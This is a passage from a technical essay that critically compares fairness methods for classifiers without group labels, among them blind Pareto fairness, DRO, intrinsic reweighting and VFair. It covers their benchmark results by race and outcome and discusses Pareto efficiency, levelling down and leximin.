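|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, both networks fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, and DRO made no difference to the worst group. It helped only when a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting all the photographs. On a task with photographs of birds, however, DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even with standard training.

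Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the weights can stop affecting the trained model. When a linear model with more parameters than training cases is trained on squared error, each step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs. The weights change only how far the step goes in each direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that training can reach from a given starting point fits every case, and ordinary and reweighted training from that point both end there.

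The paper extends the result to regression with very wide networks, assuming small training steps, no early stopping, and example weights that converge to positive values. BPF's floor ε keeps every weight above zero, so BPF meets the last condition if its weights converge. For classification with cross-entropy, linear models converge to the same decision boundary whatever the weights. For wide networks, the classification theorem adds a penalty on parameter changes. If that penalty is too weak to worsen the fit to the training data, reweighting leaves most clear-cut decisions unchanged.

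None of this applies if people with identical features have different outcomes, as in the lender example, because no model can then fit every case. BPF's collapse towards the uniform classifier on Adult suggests that those networks had not fitted all their data either. The problem is more relevant to image recognition, where the label is usually clear from the input.

Making a network larger can hurt the groups that reweighting is meant to help. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave small groups extra weight and trained networks of different widths on CelebA. The worst group's error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. Large networks appeared to rely on patterns that held for the majority and to memorise the exceptions. Removing majority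 cases from the training data worked much better than reweighting, but it requires the designer to know the groups.

Recent work explains why early stopping helps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to distinguish the rare ones from each other. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods reach the same end point. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) finds the same for a class of networks that choose medical treatments, where positive weights affect the course of training but not the problem solved in the limit.

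Another option is to retrain only a network's last layer, with reweighting. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights when that layer has too few parameters to fit all the data.

With early stopping, the designer of a blind method must decide when to stop training. Because of the zero-one equivalence, the point with the lowest worst-fraction error rate on validation data is also the point with the lowest average error rate. The designer therefore needs a different criterion, such as the worst-fraction Brier score or performance on a validation set with group labels.

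Weights that change a classifier's decisions may still harm a small group. In simulations with named groups, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds that a widely used reweighting method can shift errors onto the smaller group, especially if the outcome is more common in that group. Overall accuracy does not reveal this harm, so an institution that checks only that measure could conclude that reweighting improved fairness without any downside.

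## Whether disadvantaged groups benefit in practice

BPF gives priority to the people with the highest losses. A disadvantaged group can gain from this only if many of its members are among those people and training improves the predictions for those members, but BPF's proofs don't show that either condition holds.

### Who belongs to the worst group

Martinez and colleagues report the makeup of the worst group that BPF found in the Adult income data at ρ = 0.15. White people with high incomes are 21.4% of the dataset but 45.3% of this group. Black people with low incomes are 8.5% of the dataset but 2.7% of the group. Black people overall are 9.6% of the dataset and 5.6% of the group.

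A minimum size of 0.15 is below the critical size on Adult, so the adversary can pair each person with the rarer label with a similar person who has the more common one. The makeup of the worst group fits this account, with 45.3% White high earners and 43.8% White low earners, and 2.9% Black high earners and 2.7% Black low earners. In the dataset, a quarter of White people have high incomes, compared with 11.5% of Black people, so the adversary can form fewer pairs among Black people.

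At the critical size, a named group's share of the worst group equals its share of the errors that no classifier can avoid. BPF's results at ρ = 0.45 give a rough estimate of the unavoidable error rate, 12.0% for Black people and 18.9% for everyone. Black people would then account for 6.1% of unavoidable errors, close to their 5.6% share of the worst group.

An early version of the BPF paper gives the same breakdown for law students and for intensive-care patients. The table shows the totals by outcome and by race, all at ρ = 0.15.

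| Dataset | Rarer outcome | Its share of everyone | Its share of the worst group | Minority | Its share of everyone | Its share of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | 23.6% | 51.2% | Black | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Law school | Failing the bar exam | 5.1% | 15.0% | Non-white | 16.3% | 27.6% |
| Intensive care | Death | 11.5% | 38.8% | Black | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The share of people with the rarer outcome rises in all three datasets, but the minority's share rises only in the law student data. In that dataset, 14.7% of non-white students failed the exam, compared with 3.2% of white students. In the intensive care data, where 11.6% of both Black and White patients died, the share of Black patients does not change.

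BPF can give a disadvantaged group extra weight, but it does so when the group's outcomes are hard to predict, and disadvantage can make them easier to predict. In the Adult dataset, few Black people earn over $50,000, so a guess of low income is usually right for them and their losses are low.

### Rare outcomes, wrong labels and outliers

A high loss can have several causes. Suppose a lender correctly estimates that 1,000 similar applicants each have a 0.95 probability of repaying, and 50 of them default. Each defaulter has a cross-entropy loss of 3.00, against 0.05 for each applicant who repays, but no available model could do better. If a clerk also records ten of the repaid loans as defaults, those loans have a loss of 3.00 as well. Other applicants may have a high loss because the training data include too few people like them. Extra weight would improve the predictions only for these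 last applicants, and the lender cannot identify them from their losses.

In their survey of fairness with incomplete demographics, Wang and colleagues warn that improving performance only for misclassified cases can make a model highly sensitive to outliers. ARL is designed to avoid this by using an adversary too simple to single out scattered cases. Li and colleagues describe three methods intended to remove outliers from the data instead.

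DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), which Zhai, Dan and colleagues proposed in 2021, discards a chosen share of cases, those with the highest losses, as outliers and then protects the worst fraction of the rest. With 1,000 cases, it might discard the top 20 and protect the next 100. This works if erroneous records have higher losses than accurate ones, but if a badly served minority has the highest losses, DORO discards that minority first.

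GraSP, a 2022 method by Zeng and colleagues, groups cases whose losses have similar gradients. It treats each dense cluster as a group to protect and isolated cases as outliers.

Li and colleagues adapt this idea in a variant of their own method, intrinsic reweighting. The removal step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every training case and subtract the average gradient.
2. Measure the distance between every two cases by the angle between their gradients.
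3. Describe each case by the full list of its distances to the other cases.
4. Run a standard clustering algorithm on these lists and drop the cases that it leaves outside every cluster.

The procedure repeats these steps once per pass through the data. It has to cluster the whole training set at once, because in a small batch the few members of a minority can look like isolated cases. This is computationally demanding, since the table of distances between 30,000 cases has 900 million entries.

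Clustering may separate a coherent minority from random errors, which DORO cannot do. It helps less with the ten wrongly recorded loans in the example above, because their features, recorded labels and gradients match those of real defaulters.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on COMPAS and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, because earlier work considered both to contain outliers. On COMPAS, overall accuracy was 66.9% for the variant that removes outliers, 66.1% for ARL, and between 57% and 61% for DORO and GraSP. Intrinsic reweighting without the removal step reached 66.3%. The 0.6-point gain from adding that step is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so removing outliers made no clear difference on this dataset. The test also cannot show whether the discarded cases were errors, because nobody knows which COMPAS labels are wrong.

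### The original experiments

Martinez and colleagues tested BPF on four datasets: Adult, law school records, COMPAS and clinical notes on intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They trained it with 18 minimum group sizes between 0.05 and 0.9 and compared it with ordinary training, DRO and ARL, using the same network for each. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four.

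Martinez and colleagues scored each model on the share ρ of test cases with the highest cross-entropy, and separately on the rest. Models trained the ordinary way had very high losses on the worst group when ρ was small. BPF and DRO both reduced these losses to about the level of the uniform classifier. The main difference was that BPF performed better on the remaining cases, though they note that the size of this advantage depends on the dataset.

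These results support BPF's central claim about the worst fraction. They do not show who gained, because the test picks out the worst group by loss. For Adult, Martinez and colleagues also report accuracy by race:

| Minimum size | Method | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | ARL | 49.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 52.8% |
| 0.15 | DRO | 50.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
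| 0.15 | BPF | 52.3% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| 0.35 | ARL | 60.3% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| 0.35 | DRO | 57.4% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| 0.35 | BPF | 65.0% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| 0.45 | ARL | 68.6% | 77.5% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| 0.45 | DRO | 80.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 86.9% |
| 0.45 | BPF | 80.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 86.9% |

BPF has the highest accuracy for all four racial groups at the two smaller sizes. At a size of 0.45, BPF and DRO have the same accuracy for every group, so the Pareto requirement made no visible difference to any of them.

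In the table, a smaller minimum size lowered accuracy for everyone, and for Black people more than for White people. When the minimum size went from 0.45 to 0.15, accuracy fell by 35.5 percentage points for Black people and 27.9 for White people. Even at the largest size, accuracy for Black people was 88.0%, while always predicting a low income would be right for 88.5% of the Black people in the dataset. The table has no row for ordinary training, so it cannot show whether any race was better off with BPF than without it.

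There is also some doubt about which group sizes these figures belong to. The numbers that the published paper lists under 0.35 and 0.45 appeared under 0.25 and 0.4 in an early version. The early version also gave BPF 62.3% accuracy for White people at ρ = 0.15, while the published paper gives 52.3%.

A method can be more accurate on its worst group but less accurate for named groups, as in the early version's intensive care results. At ρ = 0.25, BPF classified 58.9% of its worst group correctly and DRO 55.9%. But DRO was more accurate for every racial group at all three worst-group sizes reported, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. On COMPAS, BPF's accuracy for African Americans was 53.0% at all three sizes. The early version suggests that noise in the data may have kept the classifier close to uniform.

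### Intrinsic reweighting

Li and colleagues argue that loss is a poor guide to how much weight a case should get, because a case can have a high loss and still have no influence on the model's parameters. Their intrinsic reweighting sets the weights by gradient. For each batch of training data, it takes four steps:

1. Find the share ρ of cases with the highest losses and average their gradients.
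2. Multiply each case's own gradient by this average, as an inner product. The result is positive if training on the case would also lower the loss of the worst group.
3. Replace negative results with zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Use these numbers as weights in the next training step.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the worst group's average gradient is (2, 1). Three cases have gradients of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their inner products with the group's gradient are 6, 3 and −1, so their weights are two thirds, one third and zero. The third case gets no weight even if it has the highest loss, and the second gets some even if its loss is low.

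Intrinsic reweighting changes the weights but has the same goal as directly minimising the worst-fraction risk. If the method uses all the data and takes small steps, every step lowers the average loss of the worst fraction. It can settle only where that loss has stopped falling, because until then at least one member of the worst group has a positive inner product. On a convex problem, it would therefore end at the same classifier as direct minimisation, which is the uniform classifier below the critical size.

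In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, overall accuracy on Adult was 75.1% with direct minimisation and 84.4% with intrinsic reweighting. If both methods would eventually reach the same solution, the difference must come from how training progressed and where it stopped. Small batches probably contribute too, because with 128 cases in a batch and a minimum group size of 4.78%, the worst group has six cases and its average gradient is very noisy.

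### Does the worst-off named group gain?

Li and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups, by sex and race or, for the photographs, by sex and whether the person looks young. They set ρ to the share of the smallest group and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared their results with minimax training that uses group labels, but not with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues give figures for ordinary training in their paper on VFair, the method that reduces the spread of losses without raising the average. They used the same datasets and attributes, and three of them also worked on intrinsic reweighting.

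The table shows the accuracy of the worst-off named group. The figures for ordinary training and VFair come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Minimum size | Ordinary training | BPF | Intrinsic reweighting | VFair | Minimax with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.78% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Law school | 2.74% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 75.3% | 78.7% |
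| COMPAS | 9.46% | 63.2% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| CelebA | 7.23% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

DRO did worse than BPF on all four datasets, scoring between 45.9% and 69.7% for the worst-off group. Li and colleagues' main result is that intrinsic reweighting did better than BPF on all four.

The worst-off named group did worse under BPF than under ordinary training, by about 3 points on Adult and about 7 on COMPAS. Intrinsic reweighting recovered this loss but added little. On COMPAS, it beat ordinary training by 1.4 points, less than its own standard deviation of 1.9.

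Comparing figures across papers is risky. Both papers also tested minimax training with group labels. On Adult and COMPAS, their results for the worst-off group agree to a hundredth of a point, which suggests that they used the same setup or that one paper reused the other's figures. On the law school data, the results differ by 4 points (78.7% and 74.7%). This is more than the gap between BPF and ordinary training, so the ranking on that dataset means little.

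Knowing the groups also brought small gains. On Adult, group labels raised the worst-off group's accuracy by one point over ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points across runs. In Wang and colleagues' COMPAS results, the accuracy gap between the best-off and worst-off groups was 2.2 points under minimax training and 6.3 under VFair. The worst-off group had the same accuracy under both methods, and the gap was smaller under minimax training because the best-off group's accuracy was about 4 points lower.

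The worst-off group in these tests is the one with the lowest accuracy, which may not be a disadvantaged group. On the Adult dataset, ordinary classifiers are less accurate for men than for women and for White people than for Black people. A method that raises the lowest group accuracy on this dataset therefore mostly helps people who are already better off.

Li and colleagues also checked whether high training weights went to members of the named group with the lowest accuracy. They ranked the training cases by weight and counted that group's members among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Intrinsic reweighting included more of them than BPF did at almost every cut-off. Its weights therefore contain some information about group membership, even though the method receives no group labels.

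### Two conflicting results for BPF

In the original paper, BPF with ρ = 0.15 is barely better than guessing on Adult. Theory predicts that it should be at least as close to guessing with ρ = 0.0478, but in Li and colleagues' tests its overall accuracy at that setting is 82.1%.

The published figures differ partly because Martinez and colleagues score randomly drawn decisions, while Li and colleagues choose the more likely label. Suppose a classifier has collapsed to nearly uniform predictions, giving the likelier label a probability of 0.53 for everyone, and that label is correct for 85% of people. Random draws would then be right 52% of the time and the likelier label 85% of the time, so the same classifier can produce both published figures.

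But Li and colleagues' classifier does not seem to have collapsed. If it had, every case would have a cross-entropy loss close to 0.69, and in the example no loss would exceed 0.76. Li and colleagues instead report that BPF's losses on misclassified people could be large, and that its average losses were the most unequal of the four blind methods they compared.

Another clue is BPF's lower F1 score on Adult, 0.48 against 0.57 for intrinsic reweighting. F1 combines the share of high earners that a model identifies with the share of its high-income predictions that are correct. If the average score and accuracy describe a typical run, BPF identified only about 36% of the high earners. High earners have the rarer label, and the adversary should have given many of them extra weight.

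The minimum weight ε cannot explain this result at the original paper's value of 0.01. That minimum weakens the protection of small groups, but the adversary can still weight one case 100 times as heavily as another, which is enough to balance the two labels for any person whose less likely label has a probability of at least 1%. A much higher minimum would explain the result, because BPF becomes ordinary training when ε equals ρ.

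Early stopping could also explain it. BPF begins with ordinary training, so a run that ends after a few rounds stays close to an ordinary classifier, with decent accuracy and some confident mistakes. In the VFair paper, Wang and colleagues chose the training round for each competing method whose average loss was closest to that of ordinary training. Li and colleagues report using BPF's default settings and mention that its code contains several adjustable settings and "heuristic controls".

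Martinez and colleagues chose settings by cross-validation and report the best ones for each group size, which could shift the result in either direction. If "best" means the lowest worst-group loss, the selection favours a uniform classifier whenever the alternatives make confident mistakes. If it means the highest accuracy, the selection favours a classifier close to one produced by ordinary training.

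The remaining candidate is overfitting, since a network that has memorised the hard training cases can also have large losses on new ones.

A rerun of the released code could distinguish these explanations by recording the average loss on the worst fraction of the training data. This loss would be close to 0.69 after a collapse, well below 0.69 after memorisation, and well above it if training had stopped early or the floor was too high. Until someone reports this loss, the 82.1% average over ten runs shows how the code performed in Li and colleagues' setup but is only weak evidence about the classifier that BPF's theory describes.

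The VFair paper reports a clearer case of BPF failing at its own task. Wang and colleagues treated the COMPAS label as a number, 0 or 1, and measured the squared error of each prediction. BPF's error was 0.51 on average and 0.63 in the worst-off named group. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would have given every group an error of 0.25, so this model was far from a minimax solution. Wang and colleagues also report that BPF ran out of memory on Adult because its design does not allow updates in small batches, but Martinez and colleagues describe training it on Adult with stochastic gradient descent. Differences between implementations may explain much of the disagreement about how well BPF works.

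### VFair in regression and classification

Wang and colleagues got their best results with VFair on regression, where the model predicts a number. Besides the three datasets with labels of 0 and 1, they used crime rates in American communities, divided into 16 groups, and face photographs labelled with age (AgeDB), divided by sex. The table gives squared errors multiplied by 100, averaged over ten runs.

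| Dataset | Average error, ordinary | Average error, VFair | Worst-off group, ordinary | Worst-off group, VFair | Largest gap, ordinary | Largest gap, VFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 12.88 | 12.95 | 19.75 | 19.08 | 7.33 | 6.63 |
| COMPAS | 23.08 | 23.15 | 24.49 | 23.83 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Adult | 11.37 | 11.49 | 14.34 | 14.24 | 10.83 | 9.92 |
| Crime | 41.15 | 41.17 | 109.72 | 106.40 | 106.56 | 104.54 |
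| AgeDB | 4.25 | 3.57 | 4.32 | 3.63 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

VFair hardly raised the average error in any dataset, as claimed. The worst-off group benefited in every dataset, but only slightly in most.

The best-off group's error is the worst-off group's error minus the gap, so the results show how much of the narrowing came from each group. On the law school data, nearly all of it is a gain for the worst-off group. On COMPAS, the gap shrank by 1.57, of which 0.66 was a gain for the worst-off group and 0.91 a loss for the best-off group. On Adult, the worst-off group gained 0.10 and the best-off group lost 0.81. A reader who looked only at the gaps would overestimate how much VFair helped the worst-off groups.

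The gains in classification were even smaller. The worst-off group's accuracy rose by 0.2 points on Adult, 0.8 on the law school data and 0.7 on COMPAS, and none of these changes was statistically significant. VFair greatly reduced the spread of losses, but moving a loss closer to the average changes accuracy only if the prediction crosses the decision threshold. These results call for caution because the row for DRO on COMPAS repeats the regression figures, apparently by mistake.

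The exception was CelebA, where accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 89.8% to 91.1% and its F1 score from 70.2 to 75.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large image network has many solutions with similar average losses, which makes it easier for VFair to find a fair one. The task was to identify hair colour, so the result is better evidence about large networks than about disadvantage.

VFair is designed to be fair to groups that nobody has named. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing the test data into 4, 10 or 20 groups, 100 times each, and ranking VFair, ARL and ordinary training on each division. VFair nearly always had the smallest gaps between groups. But with 20 groups on COMPAS, its average rank for the error of the worst-off group was 2.91 out of 3, so its worst-off group almost always fared worse than under the other two methods. On noisy data, a method can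 evidently narrow the gaps between groups without helping the worst-off group.

Random groups are also an easy test because they differ from one another only by chance, whereas real disadvantaged groups differ in their circumstances and in how well the data describe them.

### What the benchmark datasets leave out

Nearly all the evidence above comes from the same few datasets. One of them, Adult, dates from 1996, and its task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 at that time, which no institution needs to do. Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* describes newer datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace it. A lender cannot infer from Adult how a blind method would treat its own applicants, because their incomes, jobs and reasons for default are different.

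COMPAS has a more serious problem, because its label records whether the police arrested someone again. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a method that predicts the label more accurately for Black defendants also reproduces that bias more closely. This bias cannot be detected from worst-group accuracy or BPF's risk. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge the legitimate controversy over the dataset and say they use it only for benchmarking.

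The clinical notes come closest to a decision that matters, but they come from one hospital. On these notes, BPF gave more weight to patients who died, regardless of race. That could be valuable if it helped doctors recognise patients in danger. To find out, a hospital would have to measure how many such patients the model identified, and how many false alarms it raised, at the threshold its doctors would use.

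Results from one setting may not hold in another, which Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) call the "portability trap". They count hundreds of bias mitigation methods from the past 15 years and argue that the many choices behind each method make the methods hard to compare and limit their use by practitioners.

The choice of measure is one of these obstacles. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists worst-group cross-entropy and error rate for BPF, AUC for ARL, and differences in decision rates or error rates between groups for several other methods. A method can lead on one of these measures and trail on another, as BPF and DRO did on the intensive-care data.

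DRO is the only Rawlsian method in the survey's table whose listed measures include user satisfaction and whether users stay, which are closer to what a disadvantaged group would care about. The comparisons of BPF, intrinsic reweighting and VFair all use stored datasets, so they provide evidence about predictions but not about what happens when people receive or lose a loan, or change their behaviour in response. None covers a lender or hospital that adopted a blind method and tracked what happened to the people it was meant to protect.

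## What Pareto efficiency does and does not secure

Martinez and colleagues claim that BPF protects the worst-off without doing "unnecessary harm" to anyone else. The Pareto condition behind this claim rests on the moral idea that it is wrong to make some people worse off if nobody gains.

### The case against levelling down

Making a classifier equally accurate for two groups can require making it worse for one without improving it for the other, which philosophers call levelling down. *What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with possible heart symptoms. Several symptoms predicted a heart attack in white men, but only sweating did so in Black men, and no symptom did in white women. A classifier trained on such data might be very accurate for white men and no better than chance for white women. To make it equally accurate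 for both, a hospital would have to ignore the symptoms that predict heart attacks in white men, which would not help any of the women.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness measures reach equality in this way. The harms they identify include stigma and loss of solidarity as well as lower accuracy. They propose "levelling up" instead, in which the designer sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of ill patients that a system must detect. As with BPF, the assessment depends on how well the worst-off group does rather than on the gap between groups. But under levelling up the designer can stop once every group reaches the minimum, whereas minimax training keeps reducing performance for better-served groups as long as doing so helps the worst-off group at all.

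Designers can also level down without intending to. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained a logistic regression on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups, and added a penalty for unfairness at varying strengths. The penalised models moved well away from the efficient trade-offs, so other available models would have served one sex better and the other no worse. Choosing the most accurate classifier among those with nearly equal error rates does not guarantee efficiency either (*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, 2021).

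### Why someone might still want parity

Some egalitarians think that an institution owes people equal treatment even if it makes no one better off. The levelling-down objection does not refute them, since they never claimed that equality always benefits someone, but they must accept consequences such as a hospital misdiagnosing more men and no fewer women.

Improving predictions for one group can harm another group. Suppose 100 Red and 100 Blue people apply to a lender that can make only 100 loans. In each group 80% would repay, but the application form doesn't help predict who, so the lender chooses at random and each group gets about 50 loans. Then the lender adds a question whose answers show exactly which Blue applicants will repay but are useless for Red applicants. Blue's Brier risk falls from 0.32 to zero, while Red's stays at 0.32. The new classifier Pareto-dominates the old one,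 yet the lender now makes 80 loans to Blue applicants and only 20 to Red.

Dropping the question would count as levelling down if only risk mattered, but it would give Red applicants 30 more loans. Defenders of efficiency can answer that the lender should look for a question that works for Red applicants, or reserve some loans for them, instead of making worse predictions. Their case is also much stronger where nothing is scarce. If a hospital can treat everyone who needs treatment, diagnosing one patient accurately does not deprive another of care.

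Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between efficiency and equal risks to policymakers.

### Choosing among the efficient classifiers

Someone who cares about parity can also look for it within the efficient set. Balashankar and colleagues propose a method of this kind, Pareto-efficient fairness, for named groups. For each group it compares the accuracy f that the group gets with f_best, the highest accuracy that any available classifier achieves for that group:

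Pareto error = 1 − f / f_best.

The fair classifier is the efficient one whose Pareto errors vary least between groups. The table shows a synthetic example with two groups.

| Classifier | Accuracy, group a | Accuracy, group b | Pareto error, a | Pareto error, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a | 83% | 55% | 0% | 29% |
| Best for b | 63% | 77% | 24% | 0% |
| Equal accuracy | 60% | 60% | 28% | 22% |
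| Pareto-efficient fairness | 71% | 63% | 14% | 18% |

Both groups do better in the last row than under equal accuracy. In practice nobody can list all the efficient classifiers, so the method adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one for the total Pareto error and one for its variance. The variance penalty alone could favor a classifier that is worse for both groups. For example, accuracies of 66.4% and 61.6% would put both groups exactly 20% below their best, so the variance would be zero, but both accuracies are lower than in the last row. The penalty on the total prevents this unless the designer gives it almost no weight.

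Balashankar and colleagues also present a theorem that their method serves every group at least as well as strict equality would. The theorem assumes convexity and a strong conflict between accuracy and equality, and its result does not follow from the definition of Pareto-efficient fairness alone. Suppose the highest accuracy possible is 90% for group A and 60% for group B, and the lender has two efficient classifiers. The first is 84% accurate for A and 56% for B, and the second is 75% accurate for A and 59% for B. The method picks the first because both groups then fall short of their best by the same proportion. If a third classifier were 58% accurate for both groups, B would do better under equality. Minimax would pick the second classifier, which is more accurate for both groups than the third.

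With three or more groups, an efficient classifier with a smaller gap between group risks can still have a higher risk for the worst-off group. If one efficient classifier has group risks of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 and another has 0.30, 0.32 and 0.52, the second has the smaller gap but the higher maximum. Martinez and colleagues give this as a reason to minimise the largest risk rather than the gap.

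Tanji and colleagues let the designer choose the fairness measure, because it is hard to predict how minimax training will affect any particular measure. Their method trains a classifier for a given set of group weights, then adjusts the weights to improve the chosen measure. Since the weights apply to whole groups, the search stays among efficient classifiers. This method and the one by Balashankar and colleagues both need group labels, so neither can replace BPF where the groups are unknown.

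### Efficient for which groups?

Whether a classifier is efficient depends on whose risks count. BPF's solution is efficient over all groups with a share of at least ρ. If an alternative gave none of these groups a higher risk, it would do at least as well on BPF's objective, which is to minimise the highest risk among those groups of size ρ to which every case belongs at least slightly. Under the convexity conditions only one classifier attains the best value, so the alternative would have to be the same classifier.

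This guarantee rules out very little, because the collection contains so many groups. Take the population in which everyone has the same features and 20% have label 1. In a group of at least half the population, the share s with label 1 can be anything from 0 to 0.4. If the classifier gives label 1 a probability of q, the group's Brier risk is

2s(1 − s) + 2(q − s)²,

which is lowest at q = s. Every prediction from 0 to 0.4 is therefore best for some group, and efficiency excludes only predictions above 0.4. Ordinary training's prediction of 0.2 is as efficient as BPF's 0.4. With ρ = 0.2, some group consists entirely of people with label 1, and no prediction is inefficient, not even a probability of 1 for a label that four people in five do not have.

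Efficiency for a particular named partition is a much stricter requirement, and BPF can fail to meet it. The table shows three ways to divide the same population into two equal groups. BPF with ρ = 0.5 predicts 0.4 in every case.

| Share with label 1 in each group | Efficient predictions | Risks under BPF | A prediction better for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.2 only | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.2, with risks of 0.32 and 0.32 |
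| 30% and 10% | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.44 and 0.36 | 0.3, with risks of 0.42 and 0.26 |
| 40% and 0% | 0 to 0.4 | 0.48 and 0.32 | None |

If the groups are men and women, BPF gives both sexes a higher risk than necessary in the first two rows. BPF is efficient for the named groups only in the last row, where they match a worst half and a best half that the adversary might have chosen.

In the original lender example, with ρ set to one third, BPF gives both Blue and Red a risk of 0.50, although a prediction of 0.6 would be better for both. This is the same equal-risk classifier that critics of strict equality use to show what is wrong with levelling down. At ρ = 0.5, BPF predicts 0.6 and avoids this problem.

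Defenders of BPF can reply that some people do gain. In the first row of the table, raising the prediction from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the loss of everyone with label 1 from 1.28 to 0.72. These people make up a fifth of each sex, and their gain doesn't show in the averages for men and women. The reply is correct once the outcomes are known, but beforehand each person has a 20% chance of having label 1 and expects a loss of 0.40 under BPF and 0.32 under ordinary training, so everyone has reason to prefer ordinary training. The reply is stronger where an unrecorded group has a higher chance of label 1, since its members would have reason to prefer BPF from the start. BPF cannot distinguish these two situations, because the features and labels look the same in both.

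### What the Pareto condition adds to DRO

Minimax training can leave some people with needlessly high risk because it counts only the worst result. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) describes a competition between search systems in which 83% of the entries tied when judged only on their worst results. That measure alone gives no reason to prefer a tied system that did better on everything else.

Some papers nevertheless equate minimax with efficiency. Papadaki and colleagues describe minimax fairness as the "no-harm" approach to equality of errors. Tanji and colleagues state that minimax methods, including DRO, always yield efficient models. They rely on the theorem that a classifier which minimises a weighted sum of group risks is efficient, which holds if every weight is positive or if only one classifier attains the minimum. But minimax can give a well-served group a weight of zero, and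 then another classifier may lower that group's risk without raising any other group's.

The Pareto condition makes a difference only when several classifiers tie for the lowest worst-fraction risk. If a single classifier has the lowest risk, it is already efficient over the whole collection, by the same argument as for BPF. Ties should be rarer for BPF than for the search systems, because BPF averages over a fraction of the population instead of using a single worst result. This fits the finding that BPF and DRO sometimes performed identically.

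BPF also limits how much other groups may lose to help the worst-off group. An early version of the paper states this limit as a condition called proper efficiency, which requires a finite number M such that any alternative that lowers one group's risk raises some other group's risk by at least 1/M of that reduction. Under a classifier that is merely efficient, one group might miss a risk reduction of 0.3 because it would raise another group's risk by 0.0001. Martinez and colleagues rule out such choices if the ratio of the reduction to the increase can grow without limit.

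In practice the limit is loose. With the weight floor of 0.01 that Martinez and colleagues use, BPF can add up to 100 units of loss for other people to remove one unit from the worst group, at least for small changes. Plain DRO has no such limit. Few people who object to unnecessary harm would accept a rate of 100 to 1. A designer can lower the rate by raising the floor, but this weakens protection for the worst-off.

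*Pessimistic Evaluation* describes another remedy for ties, the leximin rule of the economist Amartya Sen. Leximin compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. Suppose there are three equal groups, everyone within a group has the same loss, and the lender has two options. Option A gives the groups losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and option B gives them losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Both are efficient. With ρ = 1/3, BPF picks A because it has the lower average loss, whereas leximin picks B because its second worst-off group has a lower loss. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off for moral reasons would presumably also care about the next group up, so leximin fits that view better than BPF.

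### When the available models are not convex

Suppose a lender can use only three models and cannot blend them. Their risks for Blue and Red are 0.10 and 0.50 for model A, 0.50 and 0.10 for model B, and 0.35 and 0.35 for model C. All three are Pareto-efficient, and C is minimax because its highest group risk is the lowest of the three. But no choice of group weights gives C the lowest average risk. With equal weights, A and B both average 0.30 and C averages 0.35. With unequal weights, either A or B averages less than 0.30, while C stays at 0.35.

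Training by reweighting would therefore never find C. It would switch between A and B as the adversary moved its weight from one group to the other. A random mixture of the two has an expected risk of 0.30 for both groups, but a designer who deploys the last model from training, as Martinez and colleagues do, gets a worst-group risk of 0.50. Convexity would let the lender blend the predictions of A and B. The blend would have a risk of at most 0.30 for each group, so the lender would have no reason to want C.

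Martinez and colleagues defended the assumption in their earlier work on named groups. They argued that large enough neural networks can approximate any reasonable function, so for any two networks, a third can approximate their blend. This is a fair argument for very large networks, but training may not find the blend because the loss is usually not convex in the network's parameters.

They also point out that, even without convexity, a model that minimises a positively weighted sum of group risks is still efficient. This guarantee requires an exact minimiser, but BPF's convergence result assumes only a near-optimal one. If training can miss the lowest possible risk by 10%, the lender could end up with a model whose risk is 10% higher for every group than another available model's. A nearly minimax model protects the worst-off group almost as well as possible, but another model may still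 have lower risk for every group.

### The appeal to Rawls

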